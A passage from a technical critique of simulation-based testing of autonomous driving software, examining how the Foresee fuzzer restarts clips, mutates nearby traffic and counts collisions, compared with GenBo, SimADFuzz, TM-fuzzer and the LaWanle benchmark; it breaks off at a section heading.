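The driving software also has internal state that a restart can lose. TransFuser's network uses a single time step, so it loses nothing, but its PID controllers use past errors as well as the current one. InterFuser's safety controller has no movement to track at the first frame of a clip, and may need several frames before it can project the path of an approaching car. A model that takes in a sequence of camera images would be affected more, because the earlier images would be missing from its first inputs.

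### Restarts in other testing tools

Saving the complete state avoids most of these problems. Tuncali and Fainekos (2019), in *Rapidly-exploring Random Trees-based Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, search for collisions that the car under test could only just have avoided. Their search builds a tree of partial drives. Each node stores the system state, the controller state and the simulation time, and can also store the recent history of states and inputs for software that depends on it. To extend the tree, the tool loads a node, gives the other vehicles new target paths and simulates only the next stretch. They ran this in MATLAB, where both the simulator and the controllers could save their state and continue from it.

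If either one cannot, Tuncali and Fainekos write, each run has to begin at the root of the tree, which means replaying the drive from the start. Adaptive stress testing, a family of methods that search for failures by controlling a simulator's random disturbances, can work this way because the same random seeds lead back to the same moment. Replaying restores the speeds, lights, scripts and memory together, but it requires a simulator that repeats itself exactly, and it loses much of the time that clips save. For a risky point 42 seconds into a drive, four child tests would each have to repeat the first 37 seconds to reach the start of the clip, which adds about two and a half minutes of driving in total.

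A short warm-up takes less time. *Scenario-Based Test Reduction and Prioritization for Multi-Module Autonomous Driving Systems* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) presents STRAP, a tool that cuts long recordings of Apollo's drives into segments for retesting the software after a code change. Each segment keeps at most 45 frames, or about three seconds. Before replaying a segment, STRAP replays the preceding second of the recording so that Apollo's modules can start up and recover their state. This is easier than Foresee's problem because the test is open-loop. The recording supplies all the modules' input, so STRAP has to restore only the state of the software and not the motion of the traffic. Foresee could use a similar warm-up by moving the ego vehicle and the NPCs along their logged paths for a second or two, while the driving software receives sensor data but does not yet control the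 vehicle.

### LaWanle: one turn, eight starts

The best evidence on how much a restart can matter comes from a benchmark of ordinary turns. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 269 right-angle turns from HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey, three closed-loop simulators that reconstruct real streets from driving recordings. They tested one end-to-end model they trained themselves and six released ones, including garage, which is similar in design to TransFuser. In NAVSIM, a test that scores short plans made from recorded situations, four of the released models planned 86 to 95 percent of turns successfully. When the six released models had to drive the turns themselves, they passed 36 percent on average. Most failures had little to do with traffic. The cars left the road, hit something beside it or did not take the turn. About one failure in ten was an at-fault collision with another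 vehicle.

Gao and colleagues ran each of 99 turns on HUGSIM from eight slightly different starts. The standard start released the car 25 metres before the junction. Six others shifted it half a metre to either side, rotated it by 3 degrees either way, or made it 1 metre per second faster or slower. The eighth released it 40 metres before the junction. Most models passed from some starts and failed from others on 23 to 41 percent of the turns. AutoVLA did so on 69 percent.

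The models mostly corrected the initial offsets on the way to the junction. Ten metres before it, the heading and speed offsets had disappeared, and four in five cars pointed within 2 degrees of the cars that went on to pass. Two in five of the cars within 2 degrees still failed. Inside the junction, the failing cars' headings drifted away from those of the passing cars, and the models corrected the drift too little.

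Gao and colleagues then changed the car's heading or position at the junction entry, on turns that a model otherwise passed. Rotating the car by 4 degrees in the model's more vulnerable direction caused failures on 3 of 17 turns for garage, 5 of 27 for their own model and 14 of 44 for WA-JEPA. Shifting the car by 5 centimetres caused a failure in only 1 of 176 runs. This sensitivity to heading is a potential problem for Foresee, which saves the ego vehicle's exact location but, as far as its developers describe it, not its heading. Most of Foresee's scenarios also take place at junctions, where LaWanle's models were most fragile. On Odyssey, four of the models completed 87 to 91 percent of straight stretches but only 33 to 56 percent of turns.

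How a model responds when a tester puts the car into a state may also be weak evidence of how it handles the states it reaches in its own driving. Gao and colleagues trained a copy of their model on data in which they had pushed the car off its line at junctions and labelled the path back. This copy recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, against 14 for a copy trained equally long without the new data. But it passed no more of the turns it drove by itself, and on HUGSIM it passed fewer.

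### A validity test for restarts

Gao and colleagues tested whether starting a car just before a turn was a fair replacement for driving the whole route. They compared the outcome of each restart with the outcome of the same turn in the full drive. They also measured how often two perturbed starts of the same turn agreed with each other, and counted a restart as valid only if it agreed with the full drive at least that often.

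| Simulator | Restart agrees with full drive | Two perturbed starts agree | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUGSIM | 10 of 12 | 75% | Yes |
| AlpaSim | 26 of 30 | 92% | No |
| Odyssey | 9 of 12 | 120 of 120 | No |

Gao and colleagues therefore stopped using restarts on AlpaSim and Odyssey and scored each turn within a full drive. The samples are small, and the threshold for passing depends on how much a simulator's outcomes vary from start to start. HUGSIM and Odyssey differ by a single case in the first column, and HUGSIM passes mainly because its outcomes vary more, which lowers its threshold. Gao and colleagues later repeated the HUGSIM comparison with all seven models. The restart agreed with the full drive in 316 of 363 cases, or 87 percent, the same rate that had failed the test on AlpaSim.

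HUGSIM's restarts also needed a two-second warm-up before the release, during which the model received sensor data from a reference drive along the recorded route at no more than 3 metres per second. Without the warm-up, only 7 to 9 of the 12 restarts agreed with the full drive. A run was excluded as a bad start if the simulator released the car onto another road user or if a collision followed within two seconds of the release.

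In 47 of the 363 cases, restarting alone changed the result. The overall pass rate stayed the same, because about as many cases changed from fail to pass as from pass to fail. This is good enough for a benchmark that reports pass rates, such as LaWanle, and Gao and colleagues conclude that their restarts add no bias. But Foresee begins only with drives that ended without a collision, so a changed result can only go from safe to unsafe, and the same restarts would bias its collision count upward.

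We can't assume LaWanle's 13 percent applies to CARLA, because the simulators and most of the models are different, and a failed turn is much more common than a collision. The warm-up probably also makes LaWanle's restarts more faithful than Foresee's.

### Drives that do not repeat

If the simulator or the driving software is nondeterministic, a drive can end differently even when it restarts from exactly the same state. Naziri and colleagues ran all their experiments three times for this reason and reported averages, but not the spread between runs. Foresee draws some mutations at random, so unless the mutations were the same each time, that spread would reflect both the random draws and the nondeterminism.

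Repeated runs of the same drive often differ because of timing. HUGSIM's path tracker, which converts a model's plan into steering and speed, originally stopped each calculation after 0.05 seconds of real time. On a busy computer it completed less of the calculation in that time, so the car drove differently. After Gao and colleagues fixed this, repeated runs gave the same outcome. The mixed results across LaWanle's eight starts are therefore due to the starts, not chance.

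The software can produce different outputs from the same input. Deng and colleagues replayed identical recordings to an unchanged Apollo and found that up to 10 percent of the frames differed from one run to the next. Apollo's modules run in parallel at different rates, which may explain some of this. To allow for this variation, they counted a code change as faulty only if more than 10 percent of frames differed.

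Nondeterminism also makes it harder to separate safe drives from unsafe ones in Foresee. Naziri and colleagues do not say how many times they ran each original drive before calling it failure-free. If the model crashes on a route in one run out of ten, it has a 90 percent chance of completing a single run without a crash and a 73 percent chance of completing three. If such a route stays in the test set, its clips may produce collisions that the full drive would sometimes have produced too.

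### The missing control

Naziri and colleagues report no results for the same clips rerun in sunny weather with the traffic unchanged. Without that control, nobody can tell how many of Foresee's collisions come from the restart, from chance, or from a weakness that appears even without mutation.

They ran unmutated clips once, in a test of heavy weather. They used ten-second clips and up to four points per route on the same map, with dense cloud, fog, rain and wet roads. They left out the changes to vehicle models and steering so that these would not obscure the effect of the weather. In 776 tests, the two driving models had 46 collisions: 34 from the side, 8 with pedestrians and 4 from behind. The table lists these results next to the main results for the same clip duration and number of points, which are averages over three repetitions.

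| Model | Sunny weather, traffic changed | Heavy weather, traffic unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 93.7 collisions in 1,116 tests (8.4%) | 36 in 539 (6.7%) |
| TransFuser | 28.3 in 695 (4.1%) | 10 in 237 (4.2%) |

Clips with unchanged traffic produced collisions nearly as often as clips with changed traffic for InterFuser, and equally often for TransFuser. The mix of collision types was also similar, with side collisions making up 74 percent of the total in both experiments. Naziri and colleagues present the 46 collisions as new failures that Foresee revealed under heavy weather. But these clips differ from the original drives in both the weather and the restart, and either could have caused the collisions.

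The 46 collisions also do not set an upper limit on the effect of the restart. Fog and rain probably caused some of them by hiding other road users, but may have prevented others, since Naziri and colleagues observed that both models drove more slowly and carefully in that weather. The collision rate for unmutated clips in sunshine could therefore be higher or lower than 5.9 percent. Running the full routes in the same weather would have shown how many collisions the weather causes without a restart, but they do not report such a run. The number of tests is also hard to interpret. The same setting gave about 450 risky points in sunny weather, so the 776 tests probably include several runs of the same clip with nothing changed.

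The random baseline, which uses the same restarts and mutations at randomly chosen places, offers some indirect evidence in Foresee's favour. With InterFuser, it produced about 33 collisions in the same number of tests that gave Foresee 94. If restarting were equally dangerous everywhere, the restart could account for at most 33 of those 94. For TransFuser the figures are 21 and 28, which leaves much less for the choice of moment to explain. But restarting is probably not equally dangerous everywhere. A car restarted a few metres from crossing traffic has less time to settle down than one restarted on an empty street, and Foresee picks the moments when other road users are closest. The restart could therefore cause more of Foresee's collisions than this comparison suggests.

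At 30 seconds per clip, three unmutated runs for each of the 453 points would take about 11 hours of computing. Naziri and colleagues estimate 215 hours for their main experiments, and their exhaustive search took 43 days. But three runs are too few to show that a point is safe without mutations. If a clip has an 8 percent chance of a collision whatever the traffic does, it will pass all three runs 78 percent of the time. A fairer design would give each point as many unmutated runs as mutated ones and compare the total collisions, which would take about 45 hours.

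If the restart is faithful, a collision in an unmutated clip exposes a weakness that, by luck, did not cause a collision in the original drive, and developers would want to know about it. Such weaknesses are likely, given Li, Sifakis and colleagues' findings on determinacy. But if the car began the clip standing still in the middle of a junction, facing the wrong way and under a different traffic light, the collision shows only that the software copes badly with a situation that the simulator created.

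## Changing the scene around the point

Before each child test, Foresee changes the opening scene of the clip by replacing one NPC with a different model and giving one vehicle a random steering value. The number of NPCs stays the same. Naziri and colleagues use these changes to test whether the driving software can cope with situations slightly different from the riskiest parts of the original drive.

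### Swapping the model

Foresee chooses which NPC to swap from those on the forecaster's list whose closest encounter with the ego vehicle falls within the clip. It picks the one that came closest and replaces it with another model of the same type. A car can only become another car, but a bicycle can become another bicycle or a pedestrian. The 2024 draft by Naziri and colleagues had a looser rule that did not limit the swap to the closest NPC, and it gave the example of a bicycle turning into a car.

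A replacement vehicle can differ in size and speed. Size alone probably turns few near misses into collisions. For example, two mid-size cars that cross at 10 metres per second, 0.8 seconds apart, miss each other by about 0.9 metres. A replacement for the second car, with the same speed and centre position, would have to be about 2.6 metres longer for the two to touch.

Speed can matter more, and in Foresee's published example the collision happens because the replacement car is faster. How much sooner it reaches the crossing depends on how the clip restarts. If the clip restores the NPC's original speed and the script keeps it at that speed, a stronger engine changes little in three to five seconds. If the NPC starts from rest, its arrival time depends on its acceleration. A car 20 metres from the crossing takes 4.5 seconds to reach it at 2 metres per second squared and 3.7 seconds at 3.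 The 0.8-second difference is enough to close the gap in the example above.

The forecaster ranks crossing pedestrians above vehicles, but neither mutation directly changes when or where a pedestrian walks. If the closest NPC is a pedestrian, the swap presumably replaces it with another pedestrian, and the steering value goes to a vehicle. The encounters that Foresee ranks highest may therefore get the weakest mutations, which could be one reason so few of its collisions involve pedestrians.

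A longer model could also overlap the car in front or behind as soon as the clip starts. To prevent this, Foresee computes the distance between each pair of NPC vehicles and allows only models that fit the gap. In a dense queue, this limits the choice to short vehicles. As Naziri and colleagues describe it, the check does not include the ego vehicle. This is strange, because the collision sensor is on the ego vehicle. An NPC that overlapped the ego vehicle would add a collision to the count, whereas two overlapping NPCs would disrupt the scene without setting off the sensor.

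### The random steering value

Foresee applies the steering value to the vehicle closest to the ego vehicle at the start of the clip, 3 or 5 seconds before the risky point. This may not be the vehicle that made the point risky. If the ego vehicle and an NPC approach a crossing at right angles, both at 10 metres per second, they are about 42 metres apart three seconds before they meet and 71 metres apart five seconds before. Any car following the ego vehicle or waiting in the next lane is closer, so Foresee would steer that car instead. One child test can therefore change two NPCs.

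Foresee draws a random steering value from CARLA's entire range, which runs from −1 (full lock in one direction) to 1 (full lock in the other). If all values are equally likely, half of them turn the wheels more than halfway to full lock, and 94 percent of risky points get at least one such value in their four child tests. Naziri and colleagues nevertheless call the mutation a "slight" steering change.

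The table shows how different values affect a car travelling at 5 metres per second. It assumes 20 frames per second, a wheelbase of 2.8 metres and front wheels that turn by up to 35 degrees in proportion to the value.

| Steering value | Change of heading in one frame | Change of heading in one second | Sideways movement in one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3° | 6° | 0.3 m |
| 0.5 | 1.6° | 32° | 1.4 m |
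| 1 | 3.6° | 72° | 2.7 m |

The effect depends on how long the command lasts, and neither version of the paper gives a duration. In the 2024 draft, Naziri and colleagues write that Foresee adjusts the "initial" steering angle, which suggests a single command at the start. If the NPC's script then issues its own command in the next frame, the mutation lasts a twentieth of a second and would have no effect, because Foresee drops the NPCs from a height of 2 metres and their wheels would still be in the air. If the command lasts for a second or more after the car has landed and is moving, many draws will send the car out of its lane.

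So the same mutation could cause anything from no change to a violent swerve. The heavy-weather clips, which had neither mutation, produced collisions about as often as the mutated clips in sunshine. This is consistent with the steering command having very little effect, although the difference in weather makes the comparison uncertain.

### Four child tests per point

Foresee repeats this procedure four times for each risky point, drawing a new steering value each time. According to the pseudocode, each mutation step changes both the model and the steering, so it is unclear which change caused a collision. Naziri and colleagues never ran the sunny-weather experiments with only one of the two mutations, which would have shown whether the steering value matters.

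Four attempts are not many for a random search. If 10 percent of the possible mutations at a point lead to a collision, four child tests have a 34 percent chance of finding at least one. If 30 percent do, the chance is 76 percent. One of Naziri and colleagues' research questions is how the results vary with the number of child tests, but they used four in every experiment with mutations and varied the number of risky points instead.

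Foresee also does not use the result of one test to choose the next. If the first of the four tests misses a collision by 20 centimetres and the second by 5 metres, those distances do not affect the choice of the third. DriveFuzz and AV-Fuzzer do use such scores to decide which drives to change next. Four short tests leave little room for a guided search, but a tester who could run 20 tests per point would probably benefit from one.

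### Are the changed scenes realistic?

Naziri and colleagues argue that Foresee avoids unrealistic changes, such as excessive NPC speeds, because its mutations are small and stay within the vehicles and movements that CARLA allows. They conclude that the scenes are "valid and realistic by design".

The premise that the changes are small holds for most model swaps. Replacing one car with another leaves an ordinary traffic scene. Replacing a bicycle with a pedestrian is a bigger change, since in three seconds a cyclist at 5 metres per second covers 15 metres and a pedestrian at 1.4 metres per second covers about 4 metres. The premise is unsupported for the steering value, because a value drawn from the whole range is a small change only if the command ends almost at once.

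The premise about CARLA's limits is true, but it doesn't establish that the mutated NPCs behave realistically. CARLA also allows the excessive speeds that Naziri and colleagues want to avoid, since they would otherwise have no reason to warn against them. It lets Foresee start cars 2 metres above the road. A simulator's limits exclude commands it can't carry out, such as a steering value of 3, but not behaviour that no driver would show. To support the claim of realism, Naziri and colleagues would need to compare the mutated NPCs with recorded traffic, and they don't report doing so.

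The Foresee paper defends its mutations in its discussion of threats to validity. According to the paper, Foresee keeps the number of NPCs unchanged and adjusts only those closest to the ego vehicle. The paper describes the perturbations as conservative and in line with localization error thresholds and earlier work on targeted testing.

Keeping the number of NPCs the same prevents the tester from provoking a collision by crowding the junction. Changing only one or two vehicles makes a failure easier to trace, but the change can still be large, because a single car with its steering turned fully can end up in the ego vehicle's lane.

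The localization thresholds do not support the steering range, because Reid and colleagues set them for a car's estimate of its own position and heading, not for how far drivers turn the wheel. Even if their half-degree limit for local streets applied to an NPC's heading, steering at a tenth of full lock for one second would change the heading by about twelve times that limit.

A better mutation would be easy to build. The forecaster already tracks every NPC's steering angle in every frame, so Foresee could add a small random offset to the logged angle, hold it for a fixed time, and report the offset and the duration. Large swerves could be a separate test, since real drivers sometimes swerve. But a developer needs to know how hard the NPC swerved to judge whether the ego vehicle could have avoided the collision and who was at fault.

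### GenBo: changing the ego vehicle instead

Naziri and colleagues defend their mutations by citing *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023), which introduces a tool called GenBo. GenBo also searches for hidden failures in drives that ended safely, but it leaves the surroundings unchanged and restarts the ego vehicle in a slightly different position, at a different speed or with a different heading.

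GenBo describes the vehicle by a state s = ⟨p, ψ, v⟩, where p is its position on the track, ψ its heading and v its speed. A state is valid if the centre of the car is inside the lane and neither the speed nor the angle to the road exceeds a maximum. A boundary state pair consists of two valid states that are close together, where the driving model succeeds from one and fails from the other. Success means staying in the lane for at least 12.5 seconds. Biagiola and Tonella used these limits:

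| Part of the state | Limit for a valid state | Largest difference within a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 2 m from the lane centre | 0.4 m |
| Speed | 30 km/h | 3 km/h |
| Heading | 20° from the road's direction | 7.2° |

The search begins with a valid state from a lap driven by an autopilot, a controller that is given the exact shape of the track. GenBo makes a slightly harder copy of this state and runs the driving model from both. If the model fails from only one of them, GenBo saves the two states as a boundary pair. After any failure, GenBo starts again from a new state.

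If the model succeeds from both states, GenBo mutates the pair up to three times in a row to make it harder, without running the intermediate pairs. A mutation can only make a state harder, by moving the car farther from the centre of the lane, increasing its speed or turning it farther from the direction of the road. It makes one of these changes at random and each of the other two with 30 percent probability. GenBo changes the harder state first, then applies the same difference to the easier one to keep the two close.

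GenBo then uses binary search to find the boundary. It starts with the last pair, which is the hardest. If the model succeeds from both states, GenBo mutates that pair further. If the model fails from both, the boundary must lie earlier in the sequence, so GenBo tries a pair in the middle. It continues in the harder half if the model succeeds from both states there, and in the easier half if it fails from both, until it finds a pair with one success and one failure. GenBo allows about ten runs of a pair for each of 40 starting states.

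Binary search needs few runs when the sequence is long, but with three mutations it has little advantage over trying the pairs in order. It also assumes that the states get steadily harder. Biagiola and Tonella tested this and found an overall upward trend in the car's distance from the lane centre. The assumption would be riskier in traffic, because a speed that causes a collision can lie between two safe speeds, as in Zhong and colleagues' hidden-pedestrian example.

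Biagiola and Tonella tested four versions of Dave-2, NVIDIA's small steering network, on a closed track in the Donkey Car simulator. The versions came from different stages of training, and all of them could drive the track from a normal start. GenBo still found an average of 10.7 boundary pairs for the least trained version and 5.9 for the best, while a simple evolutionary search with the same mutations averaged 5.2 and 0.8. In one of the pairs, the best version stayed in its lane when it started at about 24 km/h but left it when it started at about 27 km/h.

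A developer learns more from a boundary pair than from a single failure, because the pair shows roughly how much change the model tolerates. Foresee's child tests do not measure this. If a car at a steering value of 0.8 causes a collision, the tester does not learn whether 0.1 would have been enough, although the definition of a near miss depends on whether a small change can cause a collision.

GenBo also checks more strictly for chance results, running both states of each new pair three more times and keeping the pair if the outcome is the same in at least two runs. Biagiola and Tonella then repeated every stored pair ten times, since a model close to its limit may pass in one run and fail in the next. But they kept any pair that showed the expected split at least once, which is a lenient standard.

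GenBo partly shares Foresee's problem with realism. Its validity limits keep the car inside the lane, below 30 km/h and within 20 degrees of the road's direction. Biagiola and Tonella write that these limits ensure that the driving model can reach every valid state, but a state can meet all three limits in a combination that the model would never produce by itself. Still, the limits are explicit, and GenBo has an autopilot as a reference driver. The autopilot recovered from 89 percent of the states in which the best network failed, so most of these tests were passable. Foresee could add a similar check by running its colliding clips with a rule-based expert such as the one that trained TransFuser.

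#### Retraining on the boundary states

Biagiola and Tonella also used the failures to improve the network. They placed the autopilot in each failing state, let it drive for five seconds and recorded the camera images with its steering angles. They discarded cases where the autopilot also left the lane, added the rest to the original training data and retrained the two best versions from scratch.

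On eight new tracks, the average success rate of one version rose from 8.75 to 32.8 percent (3.7 times the original rate), and that of the other rose from 18.75 to 32.5 percent (1.7 times). Each retrained version still failed every run on three of the eight tracks, but on one track the success rate rose from 21 to 87 percent.

The experiment does not show how much of the gain came specifically from the boundary states. Retraining on the pairs from the evolutionary search helped less, but that search found fewer pairs and so supplied less new data. A fairer control would add the same number of images from ordinary driving. Better recovery also does not guarantee better driving, as Gao and colleagues found when they retrained their model for LaWanle. Foresee's developers have not reported retraining a model on the collisions they found.

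GenBo tests how well a model recovers from errors in its own position, speed and heading. Its track has no other traffic, so it can't test whether the model yields to a cyclist or brakes for a car that runs a red light. Foresee tests these situations but does not deliberately vary the ego vehicle's state. The two mutations could be combined. Biagiola and Tonella argue that their approach would also work for tasks such as collision avoidance if a tester defined suitable states and limits. The state could then include an NPC's position and speed, and the search could look for the smallest change that turns a near miss into a collision.

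### SimADFuzz: replacing and rerouting traffic

*SimADFuzz* (Yang, Zhou and Chen, 2024) presents a fuzzer of the same name that instead reruns whole drives and changes the traffic so that more vehicles meet the ego vehicle. After each drive, the fuzzer removes NPC vehicles that have moved less than 10 metres in total or have steadily moved away from the ego vehicle. It does not remove a vehicle merely for being far away.

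To find the vehicles moving away, SimADFuzz adds up the changes in distance over every 10-second window. If the sum is negative in any window, the vehicle stays. All the intermediate distances cancel out, so the sum for a window is simply

distance at the end − distance at the start.

This means SimADFuzz can remove NPCs that nearly hit the ego vehicle. Suppose an NPC comes within a metre of the ego vehicle four seconds into the drive and then leaves at the same relative speed. It is farther away at the end of every 10-second window than at the start, so SimADFuzz removes it. Foresee would list the same encounter as a risky point.

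SimADFuzz then changes the routes of the remaining vehicles, including the ego vehicle, but keeps each route on the same road segment. It replaces each removed vehicle with a new one on a random route. It can also change the weather and place pedestrians within 20 metres of the ego vehicle. The number of vehicles stays constant, as in Foresee, but most of the encounters are new.

Yang and colleagues tested the tool on InterFuser in CARLA, with ten pedestrians and only two NPC vehicles per scene. In three hours it found 24 distinct violations, compared with 14 for a version that selected and mutated scenes at random. These violations include crossing solid lines, speeding, running red lights and getting stuck. Only four of all the violations they found were reproducible collisions, though they report five in a later version of the paper.

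Changing a route is arguably more realistic than forcing a steering value, because the NPC still drives along a road under its normal controls. SimADFuzz can also expose failures in encounters that never occurred in the original drive. It is less suited to following up a particular near miss, because the near miss may not happen again once the ego vehicle and the other cars have new routes. A violation on the new routes is also little help in judging how close the original drive came to one. The rule for removing stationary vehicles has a drawback too, since a car stopped just after a bend is a hazard that the ego vehicle has to handle.

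### TM-fuzzer: adding traffic near the ego vehicle

*TM-fuzzer*, by Lin, Chen and Xi (2024), manages the traffic while the drive is running. According to Naziri and colleagues, it generates NPCs near the ego vehicle to make failures more likely. It can therefore create a close encounter on a road that would otherwise be empty. It also groups drives by their trajectories so that the search does not keep finding the same situation.

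This method can expose failures that depend on the amount of traffic. Lin and colleagues list cases where the software entered the opposing lane during congestion, planned a route that could not reach its destination, or drove so cautiously that it never left a roundabout. Foresee is unlikely to find such failures if the original drive had light traffic, because it never adds vehicles. Its clips are also too short to show that a car will never leave a roundabout, and its main measure counts only collisions.

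Adding vehicles near a moving car makes realism harder to guarantee. If a new NPC appears in front of the ego vehicle with too little room to brake, even a perfect driver will hit it. The tester therefore needs a rule for the minimum distance and speed at which a vehicle may appear, and the resulting traffic may still be denser than on a real road. Foresee avoids this problem by using only vehicles already in the scene.

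## What counts as a collision, and how collisions are counted

Foresee's main measure is the number of collisions in its child tests. With 10-second clips and up to four points per route, InterFuser had an average of 93.67 collisions across three repetitions. That number depends on which kinds of contact count as collisions and how many tests were run. It would also help to know how many of the collisions a better driver would have avoided, but the 2026 paper does not report this.

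### Five types of collision

Naziri and colleagues divide the ego vehicle's collisions into five types: collisions with a pedestrian, collisions with an object beyond the road (such as a pavement or a pole), and frontal, lateral and rear collisions with other vehicles.

| Type | InterFuser | Share | TransFuser | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 0.67 | 0.7% | 0.33 | 1.2% |
| Pedestrian | 9.33 | 10.0% | 7.00 | 24.7% |
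| Frontal | 2.34 | 2.5% | 0 | 0% |
| Lateral | 69.66 | 74.4% | 20.33 | 71.8% |
| Rear | 11.67 | 12.5% | 0.66 | 2.3% |

The paper's combined row lists 25.33 pedestrian collisions for the two models, but their separate figures add up to 16.33, which also fits the overall total.

A model's mix of collision types depends heavily on the routes it is tested on. All of InterFuser's pedestrian collisions happened in Scenario 3, where other road users cross in front of the car, and all of its rear collisions happened in Scenario 4, where an obstacle appears after a turn. In Scenarios 8 and 9, the left and right turns through traffic, every collision was lateral.

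Naziri and colleagues do not explain whose front, side or rear their collision labels refer to. They write that driving too slowly in heavy weather caused some rear collisions, which suggests that in a rear collision another vehicle hits the ego vehicle from behind. If the labels always refer to the ego vehicle, InterFuser almost never hit another car with its front, and in most collisions the other vehicle hit or scraped InterFuser's side. But if "lateral" includes cases in which InterFuser drove into the side of a crossing car, many of the 70 lateral collisions could be failures to yield.

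The types also don't reflect the force of the impact, so a scrape at walking pace counts as much as a crash at full speed. One of the published totals includes events that are not collisions. Naziri and colleagues summarize their Apollo test as finding 30 new collisions, but in five of those cases the car only got stuck.

### One result, several rates

InterFuser's 93.67 collisions came from 103 routes, 274 risky points and 1,116 child tests, and each of these gives a different rate.

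| Divided by | Number | Collisions for each |
|---|---|---|
| Routes | 103 | 0.91 |
| Risky points | 274 | 0.34 (34.19%) |
| Child tests | 1,116 | 0.084 (8.4%) |

Naziri and colleagues report a failure rate of 34.19 percent for Foresee in this setting. In their introduction, they write that Foresee surfaced "up to 6.74% additional failures". That figure is the collision rate per child test for both models together (122 collisions in 1,811 tests), not a 6.74 percent increase in the number of known failures.

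At four tests per point, InterFuser's 274 points would give 1,096 tests, but the paper lists 1,116. TransFuser's 179 points would give 716, but the paper lists 695. The paper doesn't explain either difference, but both are too small to matter. With 1,096 tests, InterFuser's rate would be 8.5 percent.

It is easy to misread the per-point rate as the chance that fuzzing a risky point will lead to a collision. It is really an average number of collisions, and with four child tests per point it could in principle reach 400 percent. If every child test had the same 8.4 percent chance of a collision, independently of the others, the chance of at least one collision at a point would be

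1 − (1 − 0.084)⁴ ≈ 0.30,

or 30 percent. The average is higher than the chance because some points would have two or more collisions.

The true share of points with a collision is probably below 30 percent, because some points are more dangerous than others. InterFuser's collision rate per child test ranged from 3.7 percent in Scenario 9 to 13 percent in Scenario 7, and the points within a scenario must differ too. Suppose that a fifth of all points have a 42 percent chance of a collision in each test and the rest have none. The average would still be 8.4 percent, but only about 49 of the 274 points (18 percent) would produce a collision, instead of 81. If each test can add at most one collision, the published totals allow a share from 9 percent (if every point with a collision has one in all four tests) to 34 percent (if no point has more than one). The exact share can't be calculated because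 the paper does not give the number of points with at least one collision.

A single test may also add more than one collision to the count. CARLA's driving score penalizes each infraction, so a drive can continue after a crash, and a car that hits a van and then a wall could count twice. Naziri and colleagues do not say how they count such cases.

The Foresee paper's introduction mentions 34,416 simulations and more than 609 individual failures. The figure of 609 matches the collisions of Foresee alone: 81 with six-second clips and 122 with ten-second clips, times three repetitions. The simulations, however, include those of two baseline methods. Foresee ran a third of them, so its collision rate was 5.3 percent, not the 1.8 percent obtained by dividing 609 by 34,416. The 609 failures are not all different, because each repetition tested the same risky points again.

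Collisions can also be counted per hour. Naziri and colleagues calculate 14.64 collisions per hour for InterFuser over 6.4 hours. That total does not match the average clip length of 30 seconds that they report elsewhere. At that length, the 1,116 tests would take 9.3 hours, and the rate would be about 10 collisions per hour.

### Fault and avoidability

None of these rates separates failures of the driving model from crashes that no driver could have prevented. Foresee can turn a nearby NPC's wheels by any amount, and Naziri and colleagues do not assign blame for the resulting collisions. Suppose an NPC is driving alongside the ego vehicle at 5 metres per second, 1.15 metres away, when the mutation holds the NPC's steering at full lock. With the wheelbase and wheel angle assumed earlier, the NPC closes the gap in about 0.6 seconds. A human driver would not have started to brake by then,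 but the collision would still count, presumably as lateral.

Most of the lateral collisions were probably not crashes of this kind, because lateral collisions made up the same share in the heavy-weather tests, which had no steering mutation.

Fault and avoidability are separate questions. In Scenario 7 an NPC runs a red light, so the NPC is to blame for a crash, but an attentive driver can often still brake in time. *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system*, by Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, describes the robotaxi company's tests of this ability, in which another road user starts the conflict and the car has to make an urgent evasive maneuver. A tester who dismissed every collision that someone else caused would miss the ones the car could have avoided. Conversely, a car that enters a junction too fast may be unable to stop in the last second but still be at fault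 for its speed.

Avoidability is the more useful criterion for finding weaknesses in a driving model. To apply it, a tester has to decide what kind of driver should have avoided the collision and how early that driver could have reacted.

### How to tell whether a collision was avoidable

Calò, Arcaini and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, define a collision as avoidable if the same software, with different settings, completes the same scenario without one. This definition needs no model of a good driver. They tested an industry partner's path planner with two kinds of search. The sequential search finds a collision and then looks for settings that prevent it, while the combined search looks for both at once. The combined search found more avoidable collisions, even where the sequential search found none. Calò and colleagues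 explain that the sequential search may settle on collisions too severe for any settings to prevent. Foresee has the same weakness, since it looks only for collisions and leaves avoidability for later.

Tran, Riviere and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*, object that flawed planner logic or another module can also cause a collision, and that new settings would fix neither. The definition is also hard to apply to InterFuser and TransFuser because their networks have no planner weights for a tester to adjust.

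#### Rules of responsibility

The searches of adaptive stress testing tend to produce crashes that are no use to developers. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, give the example of a pedestrian who walks into a stopped car. They changed the reward that guides the search, using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules. For a car at speed v₁ behind another at speed v₂, RSS requires a distance of at least

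d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v₂²/(2b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. Here ρ is the response time, a is the maximum acceleration during that time, b_min is the braking that the rear car must at least manage afterwards, and b_max is the hardest braking the front car can do. Corso and colleagues set ρ to zero, because their simulated car reacts without delay, and both braking values to 0.7 g. A car travelling at 10 metres per second behind one travelling at 5 must then keep a distance of 5.5 metres.

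RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance. When both distances are too short, the situation is dangerous and the car must respond properly, for instance by braking hard enough. Under the new reward, a collision counted as a failure only if the car had responded improperly for more than a set share of the run. Corso and colleagues sampled 1,000 runs with each reward. The car was blameless in most collisions under the original reward, whereas under the new one it had behaved improperly at some point in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run.

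Foresee already logs the positions and speeds that such a check needs. However, Corso and colleagues used only the rules for distance ahead and to the side, and most of Foresee's scenarios would also need right-of-way rules.

#### A reference driver

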